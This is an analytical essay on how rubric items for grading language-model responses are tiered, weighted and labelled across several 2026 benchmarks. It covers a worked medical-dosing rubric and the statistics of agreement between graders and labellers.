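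That loss can be large. Suppose the author gives the two very important injector items a weight of 1.0 and the other two a weight of 0.3. A response that meets every item except clarity scores 1.6/2.6, or 0.62. If the author moves clarity to the optional tier because graders disagree about it, the same response scores 1.6/1.9, or 0.84. In training, the reward for making the explanation clear would fall from 0.38 to 0.16. The effect on a trained model is less certain, since Gunjal and colleagues found that training without the tier labels worked about as well.

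The rule also makes the labels harder to interpret. Sharma and colleagues recommend using mandatory items to decide whether an agent is good enough to deploy. If the rubric's writers had moved subjective requirements to the optional tier, an agent could meet every mandatory item and still give instructions that a frightened parent couldn't follow. The person deciding couldn't tell from the tier whether the writers thought clarity was unimportant or only hard to grade.

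Sharma and colleagues found that mandatory items accounted for a smaller share of the disagreements between human graders and the judge, which they considered reassuring. This may be because graders take more care over important items, because rubric authors put the easier checks in the mandatory tier, or because there are fewer mandatory items. The researchers adjusted for the number of items when comparing quality categories, but they do not report doing so for the tiers.

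An author who wants to keep the clarity item essential can instead describe the intended reader more precisely, or add items about the order of the steps and unexplained medical terms. A response could still satisfy all of these items and be confusing. For training, Gunjal and colleagues suggest that future work could change the weights over time, putting essential correctness first and gradually giving more weight to subtler, harder-to-check qualities such as style or safety. However, their own instructions put safety checks in the essential tier from the start.

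If an author still wants a noisy item to count less, it would be better to reduce its weight than to change its tier. The weight could be the item's importance multiplied by an estimate of how reliably graders can apply it. A clarity item with an importance of 1.0 and a reliability of 0.5 would get a weight of 0.5 but would still be labelled essential. LifeSearch's format already allows this, because it keeps the must-have label, the weight and the objectivity label separate. However, its guidelines steer authors towards marking such an item as optional.

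## Labelling items by whether they can be checked

LifeSearch's objectivity label marks whether an item can be checked, as do labels in several other rubric schemes from 2026. The schemes use the same few words, mainly "objective" and "explicit", in different senses, so it is hard to tell what a grader has to do from a label without its definition.

### Objective and explicit items in LifeSearch

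Each LifeSearch item has an objectivity label and an explicitness label. Wang and colleagues define objective items as those about "verifiable facts or requirements", such as a price, and subjective items as those about preferences, such as liking a certain style. An item is explicit if the user's request states the requirement, and implicit if the task reasonably implies it.

In the population task, a user planning housing and public services in the Chinese city of Kunshan wants five years of figures and asks how the official sources define each population category. One item, labelled "objective" and "explicit", requires the response to define a resident as someone who has lived in the city for over half a year, or who is registered there and has not been away for that long. The item requiring a web address for each figure is objective but implicit, because the user wanted a series that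 someone could recheck and didn't ask for an address with every number.

Whether an item is explicit therefore doesn't determine whether it is objective. All five items the paper prints with labels are objective, and three of them are implicit. If the Kunshan user had asked for a summary that was pleasant to read, the item for that request would be explicit but subjective.

Whether an item counts as explicit or implicit depends on how strictly one reads the request. In the task comparing two universities, the user asks for the midpoint of each range of test scores. The corresponding item requires the response to average the 25th and 75th percentiles and to state this rule. It is labelled "implicit", presumably because the user named the midpoint but not the method, though another author could reasonably have called it explicit.

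LifeSearch's "objective" also covers both presence checks and truth checks. Authors have to verify facts themselves and write them into the items, so that the judge doesn't need to search the web. About 40% of items specify a number, an event or a named document, and the judge can usually just compare the response with the item. Other items leave more for the judge to check. One task asks for papers on growing winter wheat, and an item requires every paper in the response to be about that crop. The judge failed a response that listed a paper on spring wheat, which was easy to spot because the paper's title named the crop. If the title had said only "wheat", the judge would have needed to know the paper.

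The judge's definition of "objective" is narrower than the authors'. Authors can apply the label to a formatting requirement, such as the item requiring a table with one row per university. But the judge's instructions define the label as "objectively verifiable fact", which is an odd description of a table. This probably does little harm when the item is clearly worded, though it shows that a label's meaning can change even within one benchmark.

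### "Explicit" in the Arabic benchmark

*Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two pairs of labels. It marks every rubric item as objective or subjective and as explicit or implicit, but doesn't formally define either pair. Native speakers wrote the 103 rubrics, 70 for questions about Egyptian Arabic and 33 for questions about Iraqi Arabic.

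Its discussion of how to write items suggests that an explicit item contains the knowledge needed to grade it. An implicit item relies on a native speaker's knowledge without stating it. Abdoli and colleagues argue that no judge can grade such an item fairly until its author adds that knowledge. For example, they recommend writing "Mentions that the capital of Canada is Ottawa" instead of "Mentions the capital of Canada". If several answers are acceptable, the item should list them all.

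The labels in the one printed rubric, about nicknames for Iraqi banknotes, mostly fit this reading. Ten of its 11 items are labelled explicit. One penalises a response for tracing the nicknames to inflation after 2003. The user never mentioned inflation, so "explicit" can't mean that the user stated the requirement, but the item does state the mistake to look for. The only implicit item requires authentic Iraqi dialect and natural phrasing. To apply it, a grader needs a good ear for the dialect, which no author could fully write into a rubric item.

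The two benchmarks can therefore give the same item opposite labels. If a user asks, "What is the capital of Canada?", the item "Names the capital of Canada" is explicit in LifeSearch, because the user asked for the capital, but implicit in the Arabic benchmark, because the grader has to know the answer. If another user asks for an introduction to Canada's government, the item "Mentions that the capital of Canada is Ottawa" is implicit in LifeSearch, because the user didn't ask for the capital, but explicit in the Arabic benchmark, because the item gives the answer.

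Only the Arabic benchmark uses "implicit" in a sense that bears directly on whether an item can be checked. When an item contains its answer, a grader only has to check whether that answer is present. Abdoli and colleagues also contrast implicit items, which need a native speaker's judgment, with items that a grader can settle by looking for particular words. "Implicit" in their benchmark is therefore close to meaning "a matter of judgment", whereas in LifeSearch it doesn't indicate how hard an item is to grade.

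### Tags that name a program

A verifier tag is more concrete because it names the program that can check whether an item is met. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use these tags in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* to train a model that answers questions about images, such as charts, diagrams and photographs. Every verifiable item has a tag, but no fuzzy item does.

The system checks a verifiable item in two steps. A language model first extracts the relevant value from the response, without seeing the target answer. A program then compares this value with the stored target. If the target is 4/6 and the response gives 2/3, the program for mathematical expressions accepts it because the two are equal. Other programs compare text, times, lists, and points or boxes in an image. For a fuzzy item, a judge compares the response with a written reference and gives no credit, half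 credit or full credit. One such item is whether the response conveys the same meaning as the reference in different words.

Yu and colleagues require a program to check a value, not another model's opinion. Suppose an item requires the response to say that a man is wearing a red hat and standing to the left of a bicycle. A rubric writer could have the language model answer "true" or "false" and have a program confirm that the answer was "true". The rules for writing rubrics forbid such an item, which would look verifiable even though the language model had made the whole decision.

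Whether a program or a judge decides an item can change what a response must do to meet it. In one test, the question was which component in a power plant diagram uses coal and water to make steam, and the expected answer was "Boiler". A deliberately evasive response described "the main heat exchange vessel" without naming it. The extracting model found no name, so the program gave no credit, but a judge gave full credit because the description matched a boiler's function. The program's verdict is better here because the user wanted the name. In another case, a program could wrongly reject a good synonym unless the author had listed it as an accepted answer.

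Of the 58,224 items used to train the model that extracts and judges, 61.1% have a verifier tag. The other 38.9% are fuzzy but can still be objective, as with an item about what a photograph shows. The language model that writes the rubrics is instructed to make every item objective by grounding it in "image facts or logical truths". The label also depends on the tools available. In tasks that involve reading text from an image, for example, the rubric writer can use only the text program, so an item that needs another kind of comparison has to be fuzzy.

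A verifier tag doesn't guarantee a clear-cut or correct verdict either. The text program returns a degree of similarity, and the box program measures how much two boxes overlap. The extracting model can misread a response. The program compares the response only with the stored target, so it repeats any mistake the author made in the target.

### Coverage, quality and consistency

Two other schemes divide items in ways that look similar to sorting them by checkability. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) grades research reports on 50 expert-level topics with one fixed rubric of 101 items. The 66 coverage items test whether a report includes what it should, and the 35 quality items test how well it does so. One criterion is that a report should specify its scope and limitations. A coverage item under it would test whether the report does this wherever necessary, and a quality item would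 test whether it does so with enough depth and rigour.

A coverage item usually requires more judgment than a presence check. The judge has to decide what the report needed to cover and then rate its coverage from 1 to 10. A fixed rubric can't list the content that each topic requires, so experts wrote separate guidance for each of the 50 tasks, made up of concrete statements that the judge can check against the report. Much of the material for presence checks is therefore in this guidance rather than in the items labelled "coverage".

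DEER also handles most truth checks outside the rubric. A separate system extracts the report's claims and checks whether the cited sources support them. A claim that repeats an error in its source would pass, so this doesn't fully check truth. It still divides the grading more clearly than the two labels do, because the rubric's quality items call for judgment and the claims go to a system that can look things up.

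"Explicit" has another meaning in that system. A claim is explicit if it has its own citation, and implicit if its source appears elsewhere in the report. If one sentence gives a solar cell's efficiency with a citation and the next explains the figure without one, the second claim is implicit. In the reports that Han and colleagues analysed, 37.5% of the claims that needed a source were implicit. The same paper also uses the words in LifeSearch's sense when it defines a complete report as one that covers everything the request explicitly states or implicitly requires.

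Du, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *CriticGen*, use "objective" and "subjective" for two of three families of items. They trained a model to write a new rubric for each answer to a question, mainly in mathematics and other reasoning tasks. The families are:

- objective correctness, which covers facts, numbers and whether the answer satisfies the task's constraints
- subjective quality, which covers clarity, coherence, fluency and readability
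- self-derived constraints, which cover whether the steps are consistent and the conclusion follows from them

Suppose the task is to find the width of a rectangle that is 3 metres longer than it is wide and has an area of 40 square metres. The equation has two solutions, 5 and −8. One answer includes the statement that a width must be positive but gives −8 metres as the width. An item on objective correctness could require the answer 5. A self-derived item could require the conclusion to be consistent with the answer's statement that widths are positive. An item on subjective quality could assess whether the steps are easy to follow.

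In this scheme, the self-derived item is neither "objective" nor "subjective", although almost any grader would see the contradiction and LifeSearch would probably call the item objective. The families sort items by whether the standard comes from the facts and the task, a reader's sense of good writing, or the answer's own reasoning. They are closer to the rubric types in Chen and colleagues' survey than to a division of items by how hard they are to check. Du and colleagues score every item from 0 to 5, so even an item on objective correctness can earn partial credit.

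### Three meanings of "objective"

When people call a rubric item objective, they may mean that a program can decide it, that it concerns a fact, or that most readers would agree on the verdict. These often go together, but not always. Suppose a teacher asks a model for a short account of the Great Fire of London for a class of ten-year-olds:

| Item | Can a program decide it? | Does it concern a fact about the world? | Would most readers agree on the verdict? |
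|---|---|---|---|
| Is no longer than 100 words | Yes | No | Yes |
| States that the fire began in a bakery on Pudding Lane | Not reliably | Yes | Yes |
| Gives the true number of deaths | No | Yes | No |
| Asks whether it was fair to pull down people's houses to stop the fire | No | No | Yes |
| Is vivid enough to hold the class's attention | No | No | No |

A simple program could search for "Pudding Lane", but it would also accept "The fire did not start in Pudding Lane". The number of deaths is a fact, but official records list only a handful, and some historians suspect that many more people died. The item about fairness involves a moral question, but graders can easily check whether the response includes that question.

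Yu and colleagues separate two of these meanings by using "verifiable" for items that a program can decide and "objective" for items grounded in facts or logic. LifeSearch's label mainly covers facts, but it also covers formatting and other requirements. "Objective correctness" in *CriticGen* is similar.

PRBench, the finance and law benchmark, uses "objective" in the third sense, for items on which most readers would agree. *MoReBench* asks for objective items about moral reasoning, which makes sense if "objective" means that graders can apply the items consistently, as with the one about the climbing team's research funding. The request would be strange if the word meant that a program could decide the item, and contentious if it referred to moral facts, since philosophers disagree about whether there are any.

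Abdoli and colleagues use all three senses in their paper. They describe mathematics and science as objective domains because experts in those fields generally agree on what is true. They also associate objective domains with training methods that turn success into a checkable yes or no. They call invented facts the most objective type of error because they are wrong however strict the grader is. Without a definition, a reader can't tell which sense a native speaker had in mind when labelling an item about dialect.

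The three meanings also call for different evidence. One can test whether a program can decide an item by running the program on some responses and inspecting its mistakes. One can usually tell whether an item concerns a fact by reading it. An author who calls an item objective because most readers would agree on it is making a prediction about people, which may be wrong. Testing that prediction requires several people to grade the same responses.

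### What goes wrong when labels are pooled

Researchers may want to combine labelled items from several benchmarks, perhaps to train a model that predicts which items need a human grader. Matching the labels by name or rough similarity can produce badly misleading results.

Counting verifiable and coverage items as objective, and fuzzy and quality items as subjective, would hide a difference in how the items are graded. Yu and colleagues' training items would be 61% objective and DEER's rubric 65%, but a program helps to decide the verifiable items, while a judge rates all of DEER's coverage items. The 22,652 fuzzy items would also count as subjective, although their writers were told to avoid subjective items.

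Pooling can also create a pattern that holds in neither dataset. Suppose that in one dataset, "explicit" means that the user asked for something, and the judge agrees with human graders on 80% of both explicit and implicit items. In another, "explicit" means that the item contains the answer, and agreement is 90% on explicit items and 70% on implicit ones. If the datasets are the same size and each has equal numbers of explicit and implicit items, pooled agreement is 85% on explicit items and 75% on implicit ones. This gap is not evidence that judges do worse on requirements that users leave unstated, because only the first dataset labels items that way, and it shows no gap.

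A model trained on the pooled items could often classify, from an item's wording, whether the item contains the answer. But it would need the request as input to classify whether the user asked for that answer, because the same item can be explicit for one request and implicit for another. To predict a verifier tag, it would also need a list of the programs the author was allowed to use.

Labels from different papers may be hard to combine even when their definitions match. ResearchRubrics and LifeSearch both use "explicit" for things the user asked for. LifeSearch labels every item either explicit or implicit, but ResearchRubrics puts items about clear writing under communication quality, even if the user asked for clear writing. A count of explicit items would therefore miss some requirements in ResearchRubrics that it would include in LifeSearch.

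A safer approach is to choose one definition and have people relabel a sample from each dataset, with the users' requests in view. If nearly all of a dataset's "objective" items also count as objective under the new definition, its original labels may be good enough for the rest. If not, the researcher has to relabel everything or analyse the datasets separately. It also helps to ask what question each label was meant to answer:

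| Scheme | Labels | Question the label answers | What a labeller needs to see besides the item |
|---|---|---|---|
| LifeSearch, objectivity | Objective, subjective | Does the item concern a verifiable fact or requirement, or a preference? | Usually nothing |
| LifeSearch, explicitness | Explicit, implicit | Did the user ask for this? | The user's request |
| ResearchRubrics | Explicit, implicit, and four quality categories | Did the user ask for this, or does the item belong under one of the four qualities? | The user's request |
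| Arabic benchmark, objectivity | Objective, subjective | Unclear, because the paper gives no definition | Unclear |
| Arabic benchmark, explicitness | Explicit, implicit | Does the item contain the knowledge needed to grade it? | Nothing |
| Robust Rubric Rewards | The name of a program, or none | Which program, if any, can compare a value in the response with a known answer? | The known answer and the programs allowed for the task |
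| DEER | Coverage, quality | Is the item about whether the report includes something, or how well it does so? | Nothing |
| CriticGen | Objective correctness, subjective quality, self-derived constraints | Does the standard come from the facts and the task, a reader's sense of good writing, or the answer's own reasoning? | The question and the answer |
| PRBench | None, but authors must make every item objective | Would most readers agree on the verdict? | Verdicts from several graders, to be sure |

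## Applying the schemes to one rubric

Gunjal and colleagues print a complete medical rubric that is short enough to label item by item. In the accompanying question, a user asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 50-year-old man weighing 65 kg should get in the first four hours. The man has severe metabolic acidosis, meaning that his blood is too acidic because it contains too little bicarbonate. The user gives the man's blood results, including a base deficit of 40 milliequivalents per litre (mEq/L), a measure of how much base he lacks.

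The reference answer multiplies the base deficit by the man's weight and by 0.3 to get 780 mEq for a full correction. It recommends starting with about 150 mEq because rapid correction is risky. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote seven rubric items from this answer. In the table, columns marked "source" come from the published rubric and the training setup, and columns marked "added" apply HealthBench's axes, LifeSearch's definition of "objective" and the three kinds of check.

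| Item, shortened | Tier (source) | Weight as written / in training (source) | Quality axis (added) | Objectivity (added) | Kind of check (added) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula: correctly applies base deficit × weight × 0.3 | Essential | 5 / 1.0 | Accuracy | Objective | Presence |
| Dose: clearly recommends about 150 mEq over the first 4 hours | Essential | 5 / 1.0 | Accuracy | Objective | Presence |
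| Reason: explains that the first dose is only a partial correction, to avoid complications | Important | 4 / 0.7 | Completeness | Objective | Presence |
| Working: shows that 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780, before giving the adjusted dose | Important | 3 / 0.7 | Communication quality | Objective | Presence |
| Patient data: accurately uses the man's weight, pH, carbon dioxide and bicarbonate | Important | 3 / 0.7 | Context awareness | Objective | Presence for the weight, truth for the rest |
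| Severity: may mention that the base deficit indicates severe acidosis | Optional | 2 / 0.3 | Completeness | Objective | Presence |
| Pitfall: does not mention the risks of rapid overcorrection | Pitfall | −1 / 0.9 | Completeness | Objective | Presence |

All seven items are objective. A grader with no medical training could apply nearly all of them, as the instructions for writing the rubrics require. But this doesn't mean the rubric measures whether a response is medically correct.

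### Is 150 mEq the right dose?

The dose item seems the simplest of the seven, because the grader only has to compare the recommended dose with 150 mEq. GPT-4o copied that figure from the reference answer, which describes the dose as consistent with safe clinical guidelines but doesn't name any.

For less urgent cases, Pfizer's *Prescribing Information* for sodium bicarbonate gives a range of about 2 to 5 mEq per kilogram over four to eight hours, depending on severity. For a 65 kg man, that is 130 to 325 mEq. The rubric's figure is near the bottom of this range, although the man's acidosis is severe. A response that recommended 260 mEq over four hours would be within Pfizer's range but fail the item, unless the grader read "about" very loosely.

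Other sources lead to different amounts. Newcastle Hospitals' *IV Sodium Bicarbonate Guideline* (2025) uses the same factor of 0.3 for infants and children but starts with half the full correction, which here would be 390 mEq instead of 780 mEq. The guideline's factors are for children, so it doesn't establish a dose for this man, but it does show that 150 mEq doesn't follow from the formula.

Under a different formula, this patient needs no bicarbonate. Lewis (2025), in *Metabolic Acidosis*, an entry in the Merck Manuals, aims only to raise the blood's pH to 7.10. The bicarbonate level needed for this is 0.30 times the carbon dioxide pressure, which is 15 mmHg in this patient, so the target is 4.5 mEq/L, below the 5 mEq/L he already has. Lewis also notes that most experts recommend bicarbonate for severe acidosis with a pH below 7.0, and this man's pH is 7.05.

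Whether bicarbonate is appropriate also depends on the cause, which the user never gives. According to Lewis, it is generally appropriate if the patient has lost bicarbonate, for example through diarrhoea, but controversial if acids such as lactate have built up.

The dose item is therefore context-dependent, meaning that it is worded as a fact but the correct verdict varies with the time, place, person or purpose. The labels "essential", "objective" and "presence check" are all reasonable, but none indicates this variation. An author who noticed the problem could reword the item to allow for it.

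### The score without the right dose

The training weights of the seven items add up to 5.3. A response that fails only the dose item scores 4.3/5.3, or 0.81. With the written weights, it would score 17/22, or 0.77.

Very different responses can get this score. One might recommend 260 mEq, which a doctor could defend. Another might recommend 700 mEq, more than twice Pfizer's upper figure, and call it a cautious partial correction. If both meet the other six items, both score 0.81. A response that gives only the reference dose, "150 mEq over four hours", scores 1.0/5.3, or 0.19.

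*RIFT* (Qi, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) lists common defects in rubrics, based on expert critiques of 85 rubrics. One defect is miscalibrated weighting, and the paper's test for it is to work out how much of the score a response keeps after failing a core requirement. The user asked for a dose, so the dose is surely a core requirement, and letting a response that fails it keep 81% of the score looks far too lenient.

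Raising the weight alone would not be a good remedy, because it would lower the score of the response recommending 260 mEq as well as the one recommending 700 mEq. The low weight limits the harm from an item that fails some good answers. Qi and colleagues call such items rigid, because they impose narrower requirements than the prompt does. The rubric's author would need to correct the range of acceptable doses before increasing the weight.

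### Other items whose labels mislead

The rubric gives more weight to the calculation than to the dose. Together, the formula and working items give 1.7 of the 5.3 points for the steps that lead to 780 mEq. But Pfizer advises against attempting a full correction in the first 24 hours, so 780 mEq is an intermediate figure rather than the final answer.

The calculation would be central to a question like LITFL's *CICM SAQ 2011.1 Q6*, from an exam for intensive-care doctors. Candidates had to give the dose that would reverse a 70 kg man's acidosis and explain how to calculate it. That question has a definite answer once an examiner has chosen a formula. The user in the rubric's example asked what to give in the first four hours, which also requires a decision about how fast to treat.

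The formula item contains the formula, so the grader only has to look for it in the response, though the word "correctly" might suggest a truth check. A response that used Lewis's formula would fail this item and the working item. If it also concluded that the man needs no bicarbonate yet and recommended treating the cause, it would fail the dose and reason items too. Even if it used all the patient's data, noted the severe acidosis and warned about overcorrection, it would score only 1.9/5.3, or 0.36.

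The working item is about presentation, but it needs little judgment because the calculation has to come before the adjusted dose. A response that gave the dose first and then explained it would fail, although a doctor in a hurry might prefer that order.

The patient data item is titled "Patient Data Accuracy", but a grader can apply it by comparing the response with the question. The item gives only the man's weight, so the grader needs the question for the other values. The question gives a pH of 7.05, but by the equation Lewis uses, its carbon dioxide pressure of 15 and bicarbonate level of 5 imply a pH of about 7.14. A response can meet the item by copying all the figures without noticing the discrepancy.

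The severity item has a smaller problem. Its full text begins "The response may mention", which permits a mention but doesn't require one. A grader who took the wording literally would pass every response, so graders have to read "may mention" as "mentions".

### Reading the pitfall backwards

The pitfall item describes a fault and has a written weight of −1, so a response that leaves out the risks of rapid overcorrection meets the item and loses a point.

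Because pitfalls earn points in training, this item would first need rewording, for example as "Mentions the risks of rapid overcorrection". With the original wording and the training weight, responses would earn 0.9 for leaving out the risks.

This mistake can change which response wins. Suppose response A meets every requirement and explains the risks, and response B is identical except that it never mentions the risks. Response B therefore also fails the reason item.

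| | Score with the pitfall read correctly | Score with the pitfall read backwards |
|---|---|---|
| Response A, which explains the risks | 5.3/5.3 = 1.00 | 4.4/5.3 = 0.83 |
| Response B, which omits them | 3.7/5.3 = 0.70 | 4.6/5.3 = 0.87 |

The rubric would reward a model for dropping the safety warning if it were read backwards. Labeling the item objective doesn't prevent this, because graders could agree perfectly while applying the reversed item. A judge that sees the whole rubric, including the word "pitfall", might work out what the author meant. A judge that sees one item at a time and returns only "met" or "not met" is less likely to, and the program that adds up the weights can't.

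The item's last clause adds another difficulty by mentioning the risks "if only the full calculated bicarbonate amount is administered". This could mean that the item applies only to responses that recommend all 780 mEq, or that every response should warn about the risks of giving that much. A response that recommended 150 mEq without a warning would avoid the pitfall on the first reading but not on the second.

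### Ungrounded and subjective items

Qi and colleagues distinguish two defects that can make a rubric item hard to grade. An ungrounded item requires the grader to check something that has a correct answer, but doesn't supply the answer or a workable way to find it. Their example is a rubric for adding up 30 invoices that awards ten points if the "totals are correct". A subjective item relies on a word such as "clear" or "professional" without giving a standard for it, as in a rubric that awards ten points for a summary that is "clear and sufficiently detailed".

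Qi and colleagues also had a language model introduce these defects into good rubrics to study their effects. To make an item ungrounded, the model removed the expected values and sources but kept the demand for a correct answer. To make an item subjective, it replaced measurable requirements with evaluative words. The first change might turn the working item into "Calculates the full correction accurately", and the second might turn it into "Presents the calculation clearly".

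An author can fix the first version by putting 780 mEq back, perhaps with a tolerance for rounding. The second version needs examples or a rule about which steps to show, because adding a number won't fix it.

An ungrounded item can also require too much checking. A grader can't realistically confirm that "all facts are true" in a long report unless the rubric specifies how many claims to check, which sources to use and what to do if the sources conflict. The dose item has a milder form of this defect. It gives an expected answer but no tolerance, so graders must decide for themselves whether 200 mEq is "about 150".

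Qi and colleagues set a fairly low standard for anchoring a word. They accept any examples or non-trivial rules that explain it, even if some subjectivity remains. For example, they accept a rubric for a professional email that requires a greeting, a sign-off, a refusal, an alternative time and no insults, although an email could meet all of these requirements and still sound unprofessional.

Some wording is hard to classify. "Recommends an appropriate dose" contains "appropriate", which Qi and colleagues list as subjective. But if a hospital's guideline specifies the dose for this kind of patient, the item has a correct answer that its author left out. The label then depends on whether the labeller thinks guidelines determine what is appropriate.

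### A labelling procedure

A labeller can sort most items by asking four questions in order:

1. Does the item state the content it expects? If so, the grader needs a presence check. If not, but someone could look up or calculate the content, the grader needs a truth check, and the item is ungrounded unless the rubric gives an answer or a way of checking elsewhere.
2. Would the correct verdict change with the user or the date? If so, the item is context-dependent, even if it states an answer.
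3. Does the item contain an evaluative word that the grader must apply to the response? If not, the labelling is finished.
4. Do examples, thresholds or a rule anchor that word? If so, the earlier labels stand. If not, it is a judgment item.

The dose item gets a yes on the first question because it states 150 mEq. It also gets a yes on the second because the right dose depends on the cause of the acidosis and on which guidance applies. The item contains the evaluative word "clear", but the stated dose and period largely determine what counts as clear. The item is therefore a context-dependent presence check.

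The clarity item in the egg rubric gets no label from the first question, because it neither states the content nor asks for anything one could look up. The answer to the second question is no, because the item already specifies the reader. "Clearly" is an evaluative word without an anchor, so this is a judgment item.

The order matters because evaluative words are easy to notice. A labeller who looked for them first might call the formula item a matter of judgment because it contains "correctly", even though the formula is in the item. The third question covers only words that the grader has to apply, so it excludes "fair" in the Great Fire rubric's item about pulling down houses.

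The first, third and fourth questions are mostly about wording, so a careful reader can answer them without much knowledge of the subject. The second can require expertise. Nothing in the dose item's wording suggests that other doses could be right, so a labeller with no medical knowledge would probably answer no. For specialist rubrics, it makes sense to have an expert answer the second question even if someone else answers the rest.

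### How well labellers agree

Labelling criteria also takes judgment, and labellers often disagree. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) had three language models label the criteria in HealthBench's 34 standard items as factual, procedural or normative (roughly, evaluative). They used the labels to test whether normative wording predicts disagreement among doctors. The models' raw agreement was 80%, but 65% agreement was expected by chance because the models labelled most criteria normative, so kappa was about 0.43.

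Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified 91% of these criteria as normative, GPT-5.2 classified 76%, and Gemini 3 Pro classified 71%. All three results suggest that most of the criteria are normative. But the share that is not normative ranges from 9% to 29%, so a researcher who used only one model could be wrong about that share by a factor of three. Borgohain and Mariathas advise caution for this reason.

People may do somewhat better. In the first version of their taxonomy, Qi and colleagues report an average kappa of 0.64 among three human annotators who labelled whole rubrics. Raw agreement was 86.7% for both "ungrounded" and "subjective", so the difference in kappa (0.73 and 0.59, respectively) doesn't show that ungrounded rubrics are easier to recognise. Three people labelling just ten rubrics could produce each of the eight published rates of raw agreement, so the sample was probably small.

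Qi and colleagues also compared GPT-5.2's labels with those of experts, using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls with both missed defects and false alarms. GPT-5.2 scored 0.86 for "subjective" and 0.44 for "ungrounded". Experts found 53% of human-written rubrics and 87% of synthetic ones subjective. If the overall rate were 70%, labelling every rubric "subjective" would score 0.82, so 0.86 would be only a small improvement. The score for "ungrounded" is poor, because experts found about 45% of rubrics ungrounded, and at that rate labelling every rubric "ungrounded" would score 0.62.

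Agreement is lower still when models label single items. In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) had five models apply Qi and colleagues' labels to HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 conversations with 1,135 items written by physicians. Average kappa between pairs of models ranged from 0.08 to 0.30, depending on the defect. GPT-5.4 labeled 40.7% of the items subjective, but a majority of the five models did so for only 16.4%.

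Yet when the same models graded responses, kappa for their met-or-not-met verdicts was between 0.74 and 0.88. Both results can hold because the tasks differ. To grade, a model decides whether a particular response meets the item, whereas to label an item as subjective, it has to decide whether the wording leaves too much to graders in general, and there is no obvious threshold for that. Models can also agree on verdicts because they share a standard that the item never states, so high agreement doesn't prove that the "subjective" labels were wrong.

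Similar totals can hide disagreement about individual items. Dixit and Hosseini had two models label 880 items from MentalHealthBench, a benchmark of mental-health conversations. One model called 12.3% of the items ungrounded and the other 13.3%, but only 3.5% got that label from both. That overlap is 16% of the items that at least one model called ungrounded. The equivalent figure for "subjective" was 34%. Kappa was 0.17 for "ungrounded" and 0.44 for "subjective".

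Anyone who publishes labels should therefore have at least two labellers work independently on a sample, and report kappa for each label along with the shares. It also helps to record the answers to the four questions with the final label. If two labellers disagree about the dose item, their answers will show whether one of them thought "about 150" was too vague or knew of a guideline with a different dose.

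## Testing whether the labels predict how far graders agree

Graders may disagree about whether a response meets an item even when labellers agree that the item is objective. An organiser who uses the labels to decide which items need several graders is assuming that graders agree more on objective items. Anyone with a labelled rubric and a few graders can test that assumption.

### How the test works

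At least two graders independently judge the same responses against the same items, without seeing the labels. For each label, the researcher then computes the disagreement rate, which is the share of response-item pairs on which the graders give different verdicts.

These rates can be misleading if responses pass some kinds of item more often than others. Suppose two graders agree on 84% of cases for objective items and 75% for subjective ones, so the objective items look more reliable. But suppose each grader passes 90% of responses on the objective items and only 50% on the subjective ones. Random verdicts would agree in 82% of cases at the first pass rate but in only 50% at the second. Kappa, which divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible, corrects for this:

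| Label | Pass rate | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 90% | 84% | 82% | 0.02/0.18 = 0.11 |
| Subjective | 50% | 75% | 50% | 0.25/0.50 = 0.50 |

The correction reverses the ranking because the graders' agreement on the objective items is barely above chance. Pass rates could easily differ this much if, for example, most models' answers include the obvious facts but only half include good explanations of them.

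Kappa can also be misleading, because it falls at extreme pass rates even when graders are just as accurate. Suppose every grader gives the right verdict 90% of the time on every kind of item, and makes mistakes independently. Two such graders agree on 82% of cases. If half of the responses really meet the items, kappa is 0.64. If 95% of them do, kappa is 0.25. It is therefore safest to compare items with similar pass rates, and to report the pass rate and raw agreement alongside kappa.

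The test also needs many items, because a researcher would learn little about objective items in general from ten thousand verdicts on only five of them. With 200 items per label and two graders judging one response per item, the researcher could easily detect a difference between disagreement rates of 15% and 30%, because the standard error of the difference would be about 4 percentage points.

### Physician disagreement in HealthBench

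Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 verdicts that 186 physicians gave on HealthBench's 34 standard items. The verdicts cover 29,511 cases, and the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of them. They passed 77.0% of responses, and random verdicts at that pass rate would differ about 35% of the time, so kappa is roughly 0.37.

The researchers first examined what explained the variation in the verdicts themselves. Differences between items explained 15.8% of the variance, because responses pass some items much more often than others. Differences between physicians explained only 2.4%, so few physicians were unusually strict or lenient overall. The remaining 81.8% was unexplained.

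Part of this remainder is agreement, although Borgohain and Mariathas treat it all as disagreement. Their model has no term for the response, so the remainder includes cases where both physicians agree that one response meets an item and another doesn't. As a rough calculation, the variance due to disagreement is half the disagreement rate, or about 0.11 out of a total of 0.18. Disagreement accounts for about 60% of the variance in verdicts, and the other 40% consists of differences that the physicians agree on. The items account for only 16 of those 40 percentage points. The other 24 points, more than a quarter of the remainder, reflect agreement about which responses are better.

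The researchers then examined what accounts for disagreement. The rubric item explained 3.6% to 6.9% of the variance, depending on the statistical method. They conclude that disagreement depends mostly on the particular case, and that better rubrics alone won't raise agreement much.

The percentage is low partly because the outcome being predicted is yes or no. If half of all items had a disagreement rate of 15% and the other half had 30%, a label that separated the two groups perfectly would be very useful for deciding where to add graders. But it would explain only about 3% of the variance in disagreement, because most cases in both groups would still end in agreement. By the same arithmetic, if items explain 3.9% of the variance, their disagreement rates typically differ from the average by about 8 points. One item might have a rate of 14% and another 31%.

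### Normative wording and the axis label

An item's wording and labels are the same in every case, so a label cannot explain more of the graders' disagreement than the items themselves do. Borgohain and Mariathas tested several such labels.

To test the wording, the researchers used the language-model labels that were only moderately reliable. Some items contain several requirements, so they computed the share of each item's requirements that the language models had labeled normative. Disagreement was significantly higher on items with a larger normative share (p = 0.005). But a statistical model using this share, the item's word count and the response's length had a pseudo R² of 1.2%, so it predicted disagreement only slightly better than the overall rate would. An item whose normative share is one standard deviation above average would have a disagreement rate of about 26% instead of 22.5%.

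A comparison of whole items is less conclusive. The correlation between an item's normative share and its disagreement rate was 0.31. With 34 items, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.59, so there could be no relationship or a fairly strong one. Errors in the labels would also make a real relationship look weaker.

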